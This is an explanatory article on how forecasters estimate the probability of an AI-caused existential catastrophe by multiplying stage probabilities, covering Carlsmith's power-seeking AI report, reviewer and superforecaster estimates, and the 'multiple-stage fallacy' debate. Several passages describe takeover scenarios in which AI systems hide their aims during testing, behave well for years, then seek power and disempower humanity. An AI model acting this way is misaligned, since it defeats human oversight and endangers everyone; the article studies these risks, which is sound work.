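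Carlsmith puts only 40% on alignment difficulty, although he thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would not seek power in any circumstances. Developers just need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and they can restrict its abilities, monitor it and train it against visible power-seeking. Testing should also reveal many bad systems before anyone uses them, unless the systems hide their aims. On the other hand, a company may overestimate its control over a very profitable system, or may follow its competitors in using one it distrusts.

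A trillion dollars of damage is more than Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion) or the Chernobyl disaster (about $770 billion) caused, by Carlsmith's figures. He expects smaller accidents to come first, so damage on this scale requires people to have responded badly to them. He still thinks such damage is more likely than not if the earlier premises are true, because many developers will have APS systems and some will be careless.

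Going from there to disempowerment is another large step. An AI system might earn or steal money, take over automated factories, and pay or threaten people to work for it. But people could recall products, pass laws or ban whole classes of systems. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans. Such responses take time, which people might not have if AI were improving very fast. They could also come too late if AI systems behaved well for years and defied people only once they could do so safely.

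Carlsmith said he had not thought much about the last premise. It would be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future, a possibility that Greaves also raises. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power.

### How much the estimate moves

When Carlsmith tried high-end figures for the premises, the estimated probability of catastrophe rose to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Franklin had complained to Priestley about the same problem, and Carlsmith still had it after dividing the question into six parts.

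Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises. He gave 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to the systems then disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale, which multiply to 4.6%. This is close to his six-premise estimate, but he had become so used to the six premises that he didn't consider it much of a check. He would also have added a percentage point or two for routes that skip a premise, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive.

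In May 2022, 13 months after making the report public, he raised his estimate to above 10% in a note that gave no new figures for the premises. If the timelines and incentives premises were certain and his other original figures stayed the same, the product would be 9.9%, so faster AI progress alone can't quite explain the increase. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or given some weight to routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover.

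Carlsmith discussed in 2023 whether it is a bad sign when an estimate doubles in a year. A consistent forecaster expects their future estimate to equal their present one on average, since otherwise they should change it now. If someone who puts the risk at 5% sees a chance q of later putting it at 10%, that possibility alone contributes 10% × q to the average, so q can't be more than one half. A single doubling is therefore not very surprising. By the same reasoning, someone at 1% should see no more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. If they can easily imagine becoming worried, they should probably raise their estimate now.

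In November 2025, when he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology such companies were building had a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's future. This figure has no 2070 deadline and doesn't depend on the six premises, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews of a draft of the report, and twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities. They included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, several people who worked on AI safety or forecasting, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and an anonymous academic computer scientist.

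| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
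| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | above 99% | 50% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | unclear | below 0.001% |
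| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares used three stages instead of six, assigning 85% to timelines, 95% to alignment difficulty given timelines, and 95% to everything after that. The computer scientist may have misread the last premise.

The highest overall figure is almost four million times the lowest. Because the figures multiply, we can divide one person's figure by another's at each stage and see how much each premise contributes to the gap. Aschenbrenner's chain is

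0.25 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.0052

which is about a tenth of Carlsmith's. The two men agree exactly on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Aschenbrenner expected slower progress, and his 25% for timelines divides the estimate by 2.6. He halved the figure for disempowerment because he thought people could correct failures fairly easily, with help from other AI systems, good cybersecurity and control over computing power. His 50% for catastrophe divides the estimate by another 1.9. He thought that AI systems nobody managed to correct would probably have only subtly wrong values, and that these might even be better than human ones. Together the three differences make a factor of 9.9, which is the whole gap. If the two of them wanted to settle their disagreement, they could skip the question of how hard alignment is.

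Thorstad's chain is

0.75 × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0000002

or about one in five million. That is some 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate, although Thorstad was slightly more pessimistic about timelines and catastrophe. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 400 and disempowerment for a factor of 80. He wanted a stronger argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power as a means to them, and he doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. With Carlsmith's 40% in those two places and Thorstad's own figures everywhere else, his estimate would be 0.7%.

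Assigning a stage a probability of 0.1% requires near certainty about the reasons for it. Suppose Thorstad allowed a 5% chance that his reasoning about alignment was mistaken and that the right figure was 40%. He would then have to assign alignment difficulty about 2%, which would raise his overall estimate by a factor of 20.

The nine reviewers other than Thorstad, Soares and the computer scientist disagreed most about timelines, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment. On each of these, the highest estimate was roughly five to ten times the lowest. On incentives and catastrophe, the highest was at most about twice the lowest.

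People can also agree on the overall risk but disagree about the premises, which holistic estimates would hide. Wallace and the software engineer both put the overall risk at about 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, and a 95% chance of high-impact failures if the earlier premises were true. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same premises. If a breakthrough made APS systems certain to arrive, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

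Kokotajlo's stages multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. These figures can both be right if catastrophe would often happen even when one of the premises is false. His figures give a 33% chance that APS systems are possible but some later premise fails. Assuming that systems nobody can build can't cause catastrophe, it would have to happen in almost two thirds of those cases for the total to reach 65%. Kokotajlo also argued for giving some weight to more pessimistic people's views, and like Soares, he suspected that multiplying stages biases the answer downward.

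### Superforecasters on the same premises

Most of the reviewers had no public record of accurate forecasts. Superforecasters have one, at least on short-run questions, and the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them to estimate the six premises. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

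The superforecasters' medians were 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. The first three multiply to 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, so the group thought it twice as likely that companies would have strong reasons to build APS systems and would find the dangerous kind much easier to build. The last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%, so the group thought people would almost certainly contain the danger if it arose.

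The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, but their medians for its six stages multiply to 0.2%. This can happen even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose Ann gives two stages 90% and 20%, Bob gives them 20% and 90%, and Carl gives them 20% and 20%. Their overall estimates are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each stage is 20%, and 20% × 20% is 4%.

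Multiplying people's average estimates for each stage can misstate their average overall estimate. Suppose there are two stages, and one person gives both 90% while another gives both 10%. Each stage averages 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. But the two people's overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The product of the averages is too low here because the person with the higher estimate for one stage also has the higher estimate for the other.

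So the gap between 0.2% and 1% doesn't prove that the superforecasters contradicted themselves, although some of them may have. The 1% figure better represents the group's view of the whole argument, because it summarizes the answers they gave when asked about it.

The superforecasters also answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. If AGI arrived by 2070, they thought there was a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. This is higher than 1% partly because it assumes that AGI arrives and allows 130 more years for a catastrophe to happen. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, half of their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith was not sure that the two definitions differ enough to justify this gap.

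Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics, where a good forecasting record matters less. If his 95% for that premise replaced their 40%, their medians would multiply to 0.5%, still a tenth of his original estimate. Most of the remaining gap comes from the disempowerment premise.

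### Averages and medians when the stages are uncertain

Carlsmith gave each stage a single probability and multiplied them, but few people are sure whether a stage deserves 40% or 10%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), by a health economist, argues that this uncertainty changes the conclusion. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted people to challenge its views on AI. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, and it had given 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change direction.

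The economist asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each premise in a modified version of Carlsmith's argument, assuming that someone invents AGI. The group's average estimates multiplied to 18.7%, below the 23.2% they gave when asked directly for the overall risk. The economist then simulated 5,000 chains, each multiplying one randomly chosen respondent's answer for incentives, another's for alignment difficulty, and so on. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to argue that we may well be alone in the universe even if the average estimate of the number of alien civilizations is large.

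About half of the simulated chains produced estimates below 3%, and about one in twenty produced estimates of 50% or more. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% was a geometric mean, which gives very low figures more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average was just under 10%.

A few high-probability chains can raise the average, as a small example shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires four stages, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. There are then 16 equally likely combinations.

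| Stages at 10% | Share of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 16 | 66% |
| One | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| Two | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| Four | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.81%, but the average is 6.25%, and two thirds of that average comes from the combination in which every stage is high. High and low stages don't cancel out, because one stage at 10% limits the total risk to at most 10%, however high the others are.

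For someone who doesn't know which of the 16 combinations is right, the probability of catastrophe is the average across them, 6.25%. If there were 16 planets, one for each combination, on average one would suffer a catastrophe. An insurer who set premiums by the median would charge about an eighth of its expected payout.

Unlike the average, the median shows that the risk is more likely than not to be below 1%. This matters when a decision-maker can find out more before acting. Suppose that a safeguard would remove the risk entirely and would cost 2% of everything at stake. With an average risk of 6.25%, it is worth buying. But if research could first establish which combination is correct, the decision-maker would buy the safeguard only in the five cases where the risk is above 2%. The expected cost, including losses from catastrophes in the remaining cases, would fall from 2% to about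 0.95%. The research would be worth paying for if it cost less than the difference. The economist similarly recommended that funders spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

The main criticism is that the simulation draws each stage's probability independently, whereas a person who is optimistic about one stage is often optimistic about the next. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* itself describes the method as "incredibly brittle" in such cases. Suppose the stages in the four-stage example are equally likely to be all at 90% or all at 10%. The average risk is then 33% instead of 6.25%, although the range of figures for each stage is the same.

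The survey data are less extreme. When readers raised the objection, the economist kept each respondent's answers together instead of mixing answers from different people. This raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the ordinary average from just under 10% to about 17%. The estimates were still skewed toward low figures, but the simulation had substantially lowered the average by combining one person's optimism about one stage with another's pessimism about the next.

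Readers also objected to the headline figure. In the four-stage example, the geometric mean is 0.81%, the same as the median, so it has the same defect when used to price insurance. The Future Fund had said it was interested in probabilities it would be willing to bet on. The ordinary average is the right figure for that purpose, and it was well above the 3% that would have changed the Fund's direction.

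Another problem with treating half of the simulated chains as half of the possible worlds is that the chains mix opinions from 42 people, and many give a low risk simply because six random draws often include at least one optimist. A larger or more skeptical sample would change the proportion of low-risk chains without changing anything about AI. The skew also depends on which outcome is modeled as requiring several steps. If survival, rather than catastrophe, required four uncertain steps like those in the example, the same arithmetic would put the median risk of catastrophe above 99%.

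### Checking one premise at a time

Since each premise has its own probability, people can study one without judging the others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets Carlsmith's premises beside a list of closely related claims and assesses the evidence for each. One claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test existing models for this without estimating the chance of catastrophe. The results help them judge how difficult alignment is, because a system that can recognize a test could behave well only during tests.

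In a multi-stage estimate, new evidence about one premise also changes the total by an amount that can be calculated. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Someone who accepts that will probably think Carlsmith's 65% chance of advanced AI becoming feasible by 2070 is too low. Raising it to 100% increases his overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. With a tally, the same person would have to decide whether faster progress deserves its own point or is already part of an argument on the list.

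The method can also show which disagreements deserve the most research. In the survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the average figures from the 14 self-described experts multiplied to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. The largest difference was on disempowerment, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group at 57%. The economist attributed almost all of the gap to this stage, but on a logarithmic scale it accounts for about three fifths. Research on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI system would still do more to bring the two groups together than research on any other premise.

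But checking a premise requires people to agree on what it means. Carlsmith conceded that his premises were not precise enough for a prediction market. One of the AI experts among Good Judgment's superforecasters gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged them for the published spreadsheet. Thorstad and Lifland had also asked for a clearer definition of the term. Some of the disagreement in the reviewers' table may therefore be about what the terms mean.

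The later premises are also harder to check than the earlier ones. Everyone will eventually know whether APS systems are affordable. A trillion dollars of damage would be easy to recognize, but only after it had happened. Estimates for disempowerment range from well below 1% to 95%, and the evidence is indirect, such as how quickly companies and governments have corrected smaller failures. No experiment can settle whether a future run by AI systems would be a catastrophe, because that depends partly on what makes a future good.

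## Does multiplying stages bias the answer?

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, suspected that multiplying stages makes a catastrophe look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also worked, had named this error the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. Someone lists the stages leading to an event, assigns each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a small number. Yudkowsky thought people could get a small number this way for almost any event, including ones that go on to happen.

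He argued that people judge the later stages without fully assuming that the earlier ones came true, and that they leave out other routes to the same outcome. He also argued that they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so every stage they add lowers the answer.

These objections apply to the stages and probabilities that people put into the chain rule, not to the rule itself. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" hides this, because critics can use it to dismiss any estimate with several stages without finding which number is wrong.

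### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later encyclopedia-style version of the argument, lists Silver's six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.

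By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on such questions, implied 74%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already beaten most of his rivals. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* described the nomination as "near-inevitable" by early February, around the time Iowa and New Hampshire voted. Silver's figures for the last three stages would have given Trump a 12.5% chance at that point.

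Yudkowsky accepted that a low forecast in August might have been reasonable. The market price raises that forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%, if we keep Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and use 74% for the last two together. To raise it much further, we would have to show that the probabilities for the earlier stages were also too low.

The 74% also reflects the particular way Trump won. In August, Silver needed an average over all the ways Trump might have passed four stages, including narrow wins that would have left him weak. If his chance was 74% after half of them and 20% after the other half, the right figure was 47%. That is still almost twice Silver's 25%, so he probably underrated the later stages. But we can't tell from one nomination how often forecasters make this mistake, or how big it usually is.

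### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had gone well, and that a footnote had said so. For example, his probability that his cryonics organization would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had included only one route to revival, scanning the frozen brain and running it on a computer, because he thought no other was at all likely. He gave physical revival less than 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated skeptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and that before building the model he had chosen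 a probability above which he would sign up.

But Kaufman conceded that his first version had so many entries for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having watched several unlikely steps succeed, and to believe everything one would then believe. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of Kaufman's body being frozen well and staying frozen, which had only about a 3% chance on Kaufman's figures. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Most of the remaining obstacles would then be smaller too, including the risk that nobody ever develops the technology to read a frozen brain. With about 30 probabilities in the model, Kaufman could hardly have considered every such explanation.

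Kaufman wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy, and he offered one where it works. Businesses predict what share of a website's visitors will buy something by estimating the share who continue at each step and multiplying. He said this does much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, which nobody can do for the later stages of an AI catastrophe.

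### One cause behind every stage

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimists are right about AI, in which case each of five stages toward catastrophe has a 90% chance. Otherwise the optimists are right and each stage has a 20% chance. Averaged over the two views, each stage has a chance of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%. Multiplying 34% by itself five times gives less than 0.5%. The true probability is

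0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.2⁵ = 0.118

or about 12%, which is 26 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the pessimists are right, since they are right or wrong about all five stages together.

The chain rule gives the same 12% if the forecaster updates after every stage:

| Stage | Chance, given the earlier stages | Chance that the pessimists are right, once this stage has come true |
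|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 53% |
| 2 | 57% | 84% |
| 3 | 78% | 96% |
| 4 | 87% | 99% |
| 5 | 89% | 99.8% |

A forecaster who initially thinks the pessimists are probably wrong must therefore judge the fifth stage as if 99% sure that the pessimists are right. Few people can do this just by imagining it. If the forecaster knows the rule but moves each figure only half as far from 34% as they should, the product is 3.2%, about a quarter of the correct answer. It is easier to calculate the whole chain under each view and average the two results.

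Carlsmith's reviewers tended to give higher probabilities to the other premises when they gave a higher probability to one. In 2023 a contributor to the forum LessWrong converted their answers to log-odds and correlated each premise with every other. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each sign were a coin flip, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

The contributor told readers to put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations are not independent, a result that would be unlikely by chance may still be due to chance, and the calculation might not have appeared if it had come out the other way. Soares's figures are also a problem. He gave only three numbers, and the contributor divided two of them evenly among the last five premises, which gave Soares a very high figure for each. Without Soares, the other reviewers' figures produce ten positive correlations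 out of 15, and coin flips would give at least that many 15% of the time.

Even a strong correlation between reviewers would not show that any of them had failed to condition on the earlier premises. Kokotajlo may have conditioned correctly and still found each later premise likely. The correlation matters to someone who doesn't know whether to believe Kokotajlo or Garfinkel, because that person is in the same position as the forecaster with two views.

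The same contributor made a better argument that doesn't depend on the correlations. People usually estimate the risk from AI because someone else has told them it is high. If the first three stages come true, that is evidence for the other person's whole way of thinking, including parts the forecaster has never understood. Similarly, an investor who has lost money betting against the market three days in a row should hesitate to do it a fourth time, even if the stocks and the reasons were different each day.

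Conditioning can also lower a stage's probability. A trillion-dollar disaster caused by AI might frighten governments into strict controls, which would make the next stage, disempowerment, less likely. A forecaster who ignored this would overestimate the risk. So failing to condition doesn't always make the estimate too low, although it does whenever one hidden cause, such as the pessimists being right, raises the chance of every stage.

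### Routes outside the chain

A chain gives only a lower bound if the outcome can happen without one of the stages. Yudkowsky thought this hadn't mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage never had to happen. Dropping the sixth stage would have doubled Silver's estimate to about 3%.

Carlsmith answered this charge in an online discussion of his report. He argued that almost any catastrophe of the kind he was describing would make his last three premises true, since AI systems can hardly take over without seeking power, doing enormous damage and disempowering people. His timelines premise is also weak enough that most scenarios satisfy it. The other two premises, about incentives and alignment difficulty, could be false even in a catastrophe. For example, someone might accidentally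 release a dangerous system that had never looked attractive to use. Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk and invited critics to name others.

If the omitted routes account for half of the total risk, his original estimate of 5% becomes 10%. If they account for two thirds, it becomes 15%. They would have to account for 93% for his estimate to reach Soares's minimum of 77%. Most of the disagreement between the two men must therefore be about the premises.

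### Timid numbers

If six stages each have a 95% chance, their combined probability is 74%. If a cautious forecaster puts each stage at 80%, the combined probability is 26%. Both 95% and 80% could be described as "very likely", and few readers would object to either.

Yudkowsky thought this was especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. The market price for Trump in March 2016 implied about a 90% chance that he would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Without the market, those figures would have sounded rash. But a forecaster who refuses to go that high can make any event look improbable by adding stages. For a six-stage event to have a 90% chance, the stages must have an average probability of more than 98%.

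One commenter objected to the warning about too little confidence because people are usually too confident in flimsy models. Another pointed out that both complaints can be right, because the probability given to each stage is underconfident but the product of those probabilities is extreme.

The same timidity raises the estimate when a stage is improbable. Suppose five stages each have a 95% chance and the sixth has a 1% chance, so the true total is about 0.8%. A forecaster who writes 80% for each of the five and 10% for the sixth gets 3.3%, about four times the true figure. Thorstad, who gave alignment difficulty a 0.1% chance, could accuse the other reviewers of avoiding very low numbers. Avoiding extreme numbers makes the answer too low only if most of the stages are in fact likely.

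One simple check is to leave out stages that are nearly certain, as Kaufman did in a later version of his cryonics model. Omitting a stage that deserves 99% barely changes the total, but cautiously giving it 80% cuts the total by a fifth. Another check is to restate the argument with fewer stages, as Carlsmith did with his three-premise version, which gave nearly the same answer.

### What survival requires

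Carlsmith asked what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Soares, who sees catastrophe as disjunctive, and Eli Lifland thought it more natural to ask what has to go right for people to survive. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure "much too low".

Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. The equivalent for AI would be a lasting state of the world in which nobody releases a system that takes over. He thought Carlsmith's premises led readers to imagine a particular AI system, or set of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. This makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be.

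The number of developers can greatly affect the risk. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they all use the same methods, so that either all of their systems are disastrous or none are, the chance is still 5%. Correlation therefore lowers the chance that at least one of several possible failures occurs, although it raises the chance that every stage in a sequence occurs.

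Carlsmith replied that a "win state" was too broad a target, because reaching a good future also means avoiding human misuse of AI, disappointing outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that the world has to reach a state where nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have emphasized this more. Lifland answered that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

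Estimating the chance of survival instead of the chance of catastrophe can greatly change the answer, even though the two probabilities must add up to 100%. A reader might accept all six of Carlsmith's numbers and get a 5% chance of catastrophe. The same reader might then list five things that survival requires, give each an 80% chance, and get a 33% chance of survival, which implies a 67% chance of catastrophe. At least one of those sets of numbers is wrong, but a reader who tried only one framing would not notice the conflict.

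Another participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's report suggested that a chain's estimate is most likely to be too low when competent people are trying to bring about the outcome. Most of the uncertainty is then about how hard and how well they are trying, which affects every stage. Trump's campaign is an example. In an AI catastrophe, most people would be working to prevent the later stages, which makes an underestimate less likely. But a capable, power-seeking AI system would be working towards those stages, and if it was skillful enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage, it would probably be good at the next stage too.

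### The mirror-image error

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people who list alternative routes to a catastrophe can exaggerate the risk just as easily. Suppose six independent routes each really have a 1% chance. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. Someone who carelessly gives each route 10% gets 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, and with 20 such routes would get 88%. A 10% chance sounds modest for a single route, just as an 80% chance sounds generous for a single stage.

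Overlapping routes to the same outcome cause more trouble. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, and the chances of war with Russia and war with China at 50% each. These figures are consistent only if the country would fight both or neither. If the two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be 75%.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, describes a version in which the stages are years. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the year 2093 gives survival in that year a reasonable-sounding 99%. Giving every year the same 99% implies a 63% chance of extinction by the end of the century. But a world that has lived safely with superintelligence for decades has probably learned how to do so, and its chance of surviving another year should be well above 99%. The forecaster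 has again failed to condition, by treating each year of survival as no evidence about the next.

Not dividing the question is also risky. Carlsmith warned that people who judge a claim as a whole may not notice how many things must be true for it to hold. In *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) thought that Yudkowsky's analysis might help explain why people allegedly fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. In everyday life, success at one step is usually a good sign for the next, so not multiplying may often serve people well, but it would mislead them when the steps really are independent.

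### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

A recent argument between two people who both take the risk seriously turned on all three of Yudkowsky's charges. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Adelstein thought that catastrophe could be avoided at any of five points:

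| Stage | Adelstein's probability, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to give them acceptable goals | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods fail too | 30% |
| No near-miss leads people to shut the technology down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

These multiply to 2.6%, which he called insanely high for a risk of this kind.

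Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. In a passage that Harms quotes, he agreed that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages and being falsely modest about each. But he added that people can also forget to multiply, and that he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who gets through three stages will very likely get through the rest, whereas an AI system with bad goals is not almost certain to be able to kill everyone.

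Harms replied that saying one has conditioned on earlier failures is not the same as having done it. Adelstein was optimistic about more sophisticated methods partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the behavior they want. But ordinary training already uses reinforcement learning, and this stage assumes that ordinary training has failed. Harms suggested merging the two stages and giving a 91% chance that one approach or the other works. The total stays the same, because the chance that both fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, but the double counting is easier to see. If Adelstein removed the repeated reasons and gave the sophisticated methods a 70% chance of failing, his estimate would rise to 6%.

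Harms also thought that a 60% chance of people shutting the technology down in time was far too high. For that to happen, the AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. With that figure as well, Adelstein's estimate would be 10%. Harms was using the method he had just criticized, and his calculation has the same weakness. A sufficiently terrifying incident would make people more likely to notice, unite and accept a ban, so the five probabilities should rise together.

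Adelstein's review included some of the routes that Harms found missing, but outside the chain. It gave a separate figure of about 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future, or for AI leading to it in some other way. Harms also mentioned a single rogue system in a world where most are safe, and a gradual loss of control as people compete to keep up. Part of their disagreement on these points was about which event the 2.6% was meant to describe.

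Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might never build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. That removes the double counting, but it leaves almost everything the two men disagree about inside one overall judgment. A reader who gave the second stage 90% could not tell whether Harms would disagree with them about training, warning signs or what a superintelligence could do.

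Naming the fallacy did little to settle the matter. In the Doom Debates podcast episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), the host challenged Adelstein's chain as a possible case of it. In a comment on *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of Harms's essay, he admitted that he had not managed to pin down the problem with the stages the way Harms had.

In his review, Adelstein notes that someone who puts the risk at 1% but sees even a small chance that 30% is right should usually raise their estimate. He also says that he greatly respects Lifland, who puts the risk at about one in three, and that a figure near 30% is not "totally insane". If Adelstein gave Lifland's figure a 10% chance of being right, that possibility alone would contribute 3.3 percentage points, more than his entire 2.6% estimate.

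## Experiments and track records for forecasts built from parts

Harms and Adelstein could not settle by argument whether dividing the question had made the risk look too small. Psychologists have tested dividing questions into parts since the 1970s by asking some people for an answer directly and asking others to estimate its parts. Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers, and few involve a long chain of conditional probabilities like Carlsmith's. Some forecasts about the speed of AI progress have also resolved, which adds a small track record.

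### Estimating quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 business students to estimate quantities such as the weight of tobacco that the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated components such as the population, the share of people who smoked cigarettes, pipes or cigars, how much they smoked, and how many cigarettes make a pound. The researchers then calculated the answer from these estimates.

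They measured error as a ratio, so if the right answer is 10, both 2 and 50 are off by a factor of 5. In one group, the median direct answer about tobacco was off by a factor of 103, and the median answer built from parts was off by a factor of 2.1. Of 13 such comparisons, splitting did significantly better in nine and worse in one. It helped most on the questions the students knew least about, although they were still far off on the hardest one. Students in one group were typically off by a factor of 831 when they directly estimated how many postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in for a radio contest, and by a factor of 148 when they answered in parts.

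The researchers had split the problems into parts themselves. In a side test, 11 students who split two problems on their own did worse on both than 11 who were given a ready-made split, though the differences could be due to chance. Someone estimating AI risk has to devise their own split or borrow one, often from a person who already has a view about the answer.

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) found that splitting an estimate into parts can also make it less accurate. The study collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people. The table gives the average factor by which the estimates were wrong.

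| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
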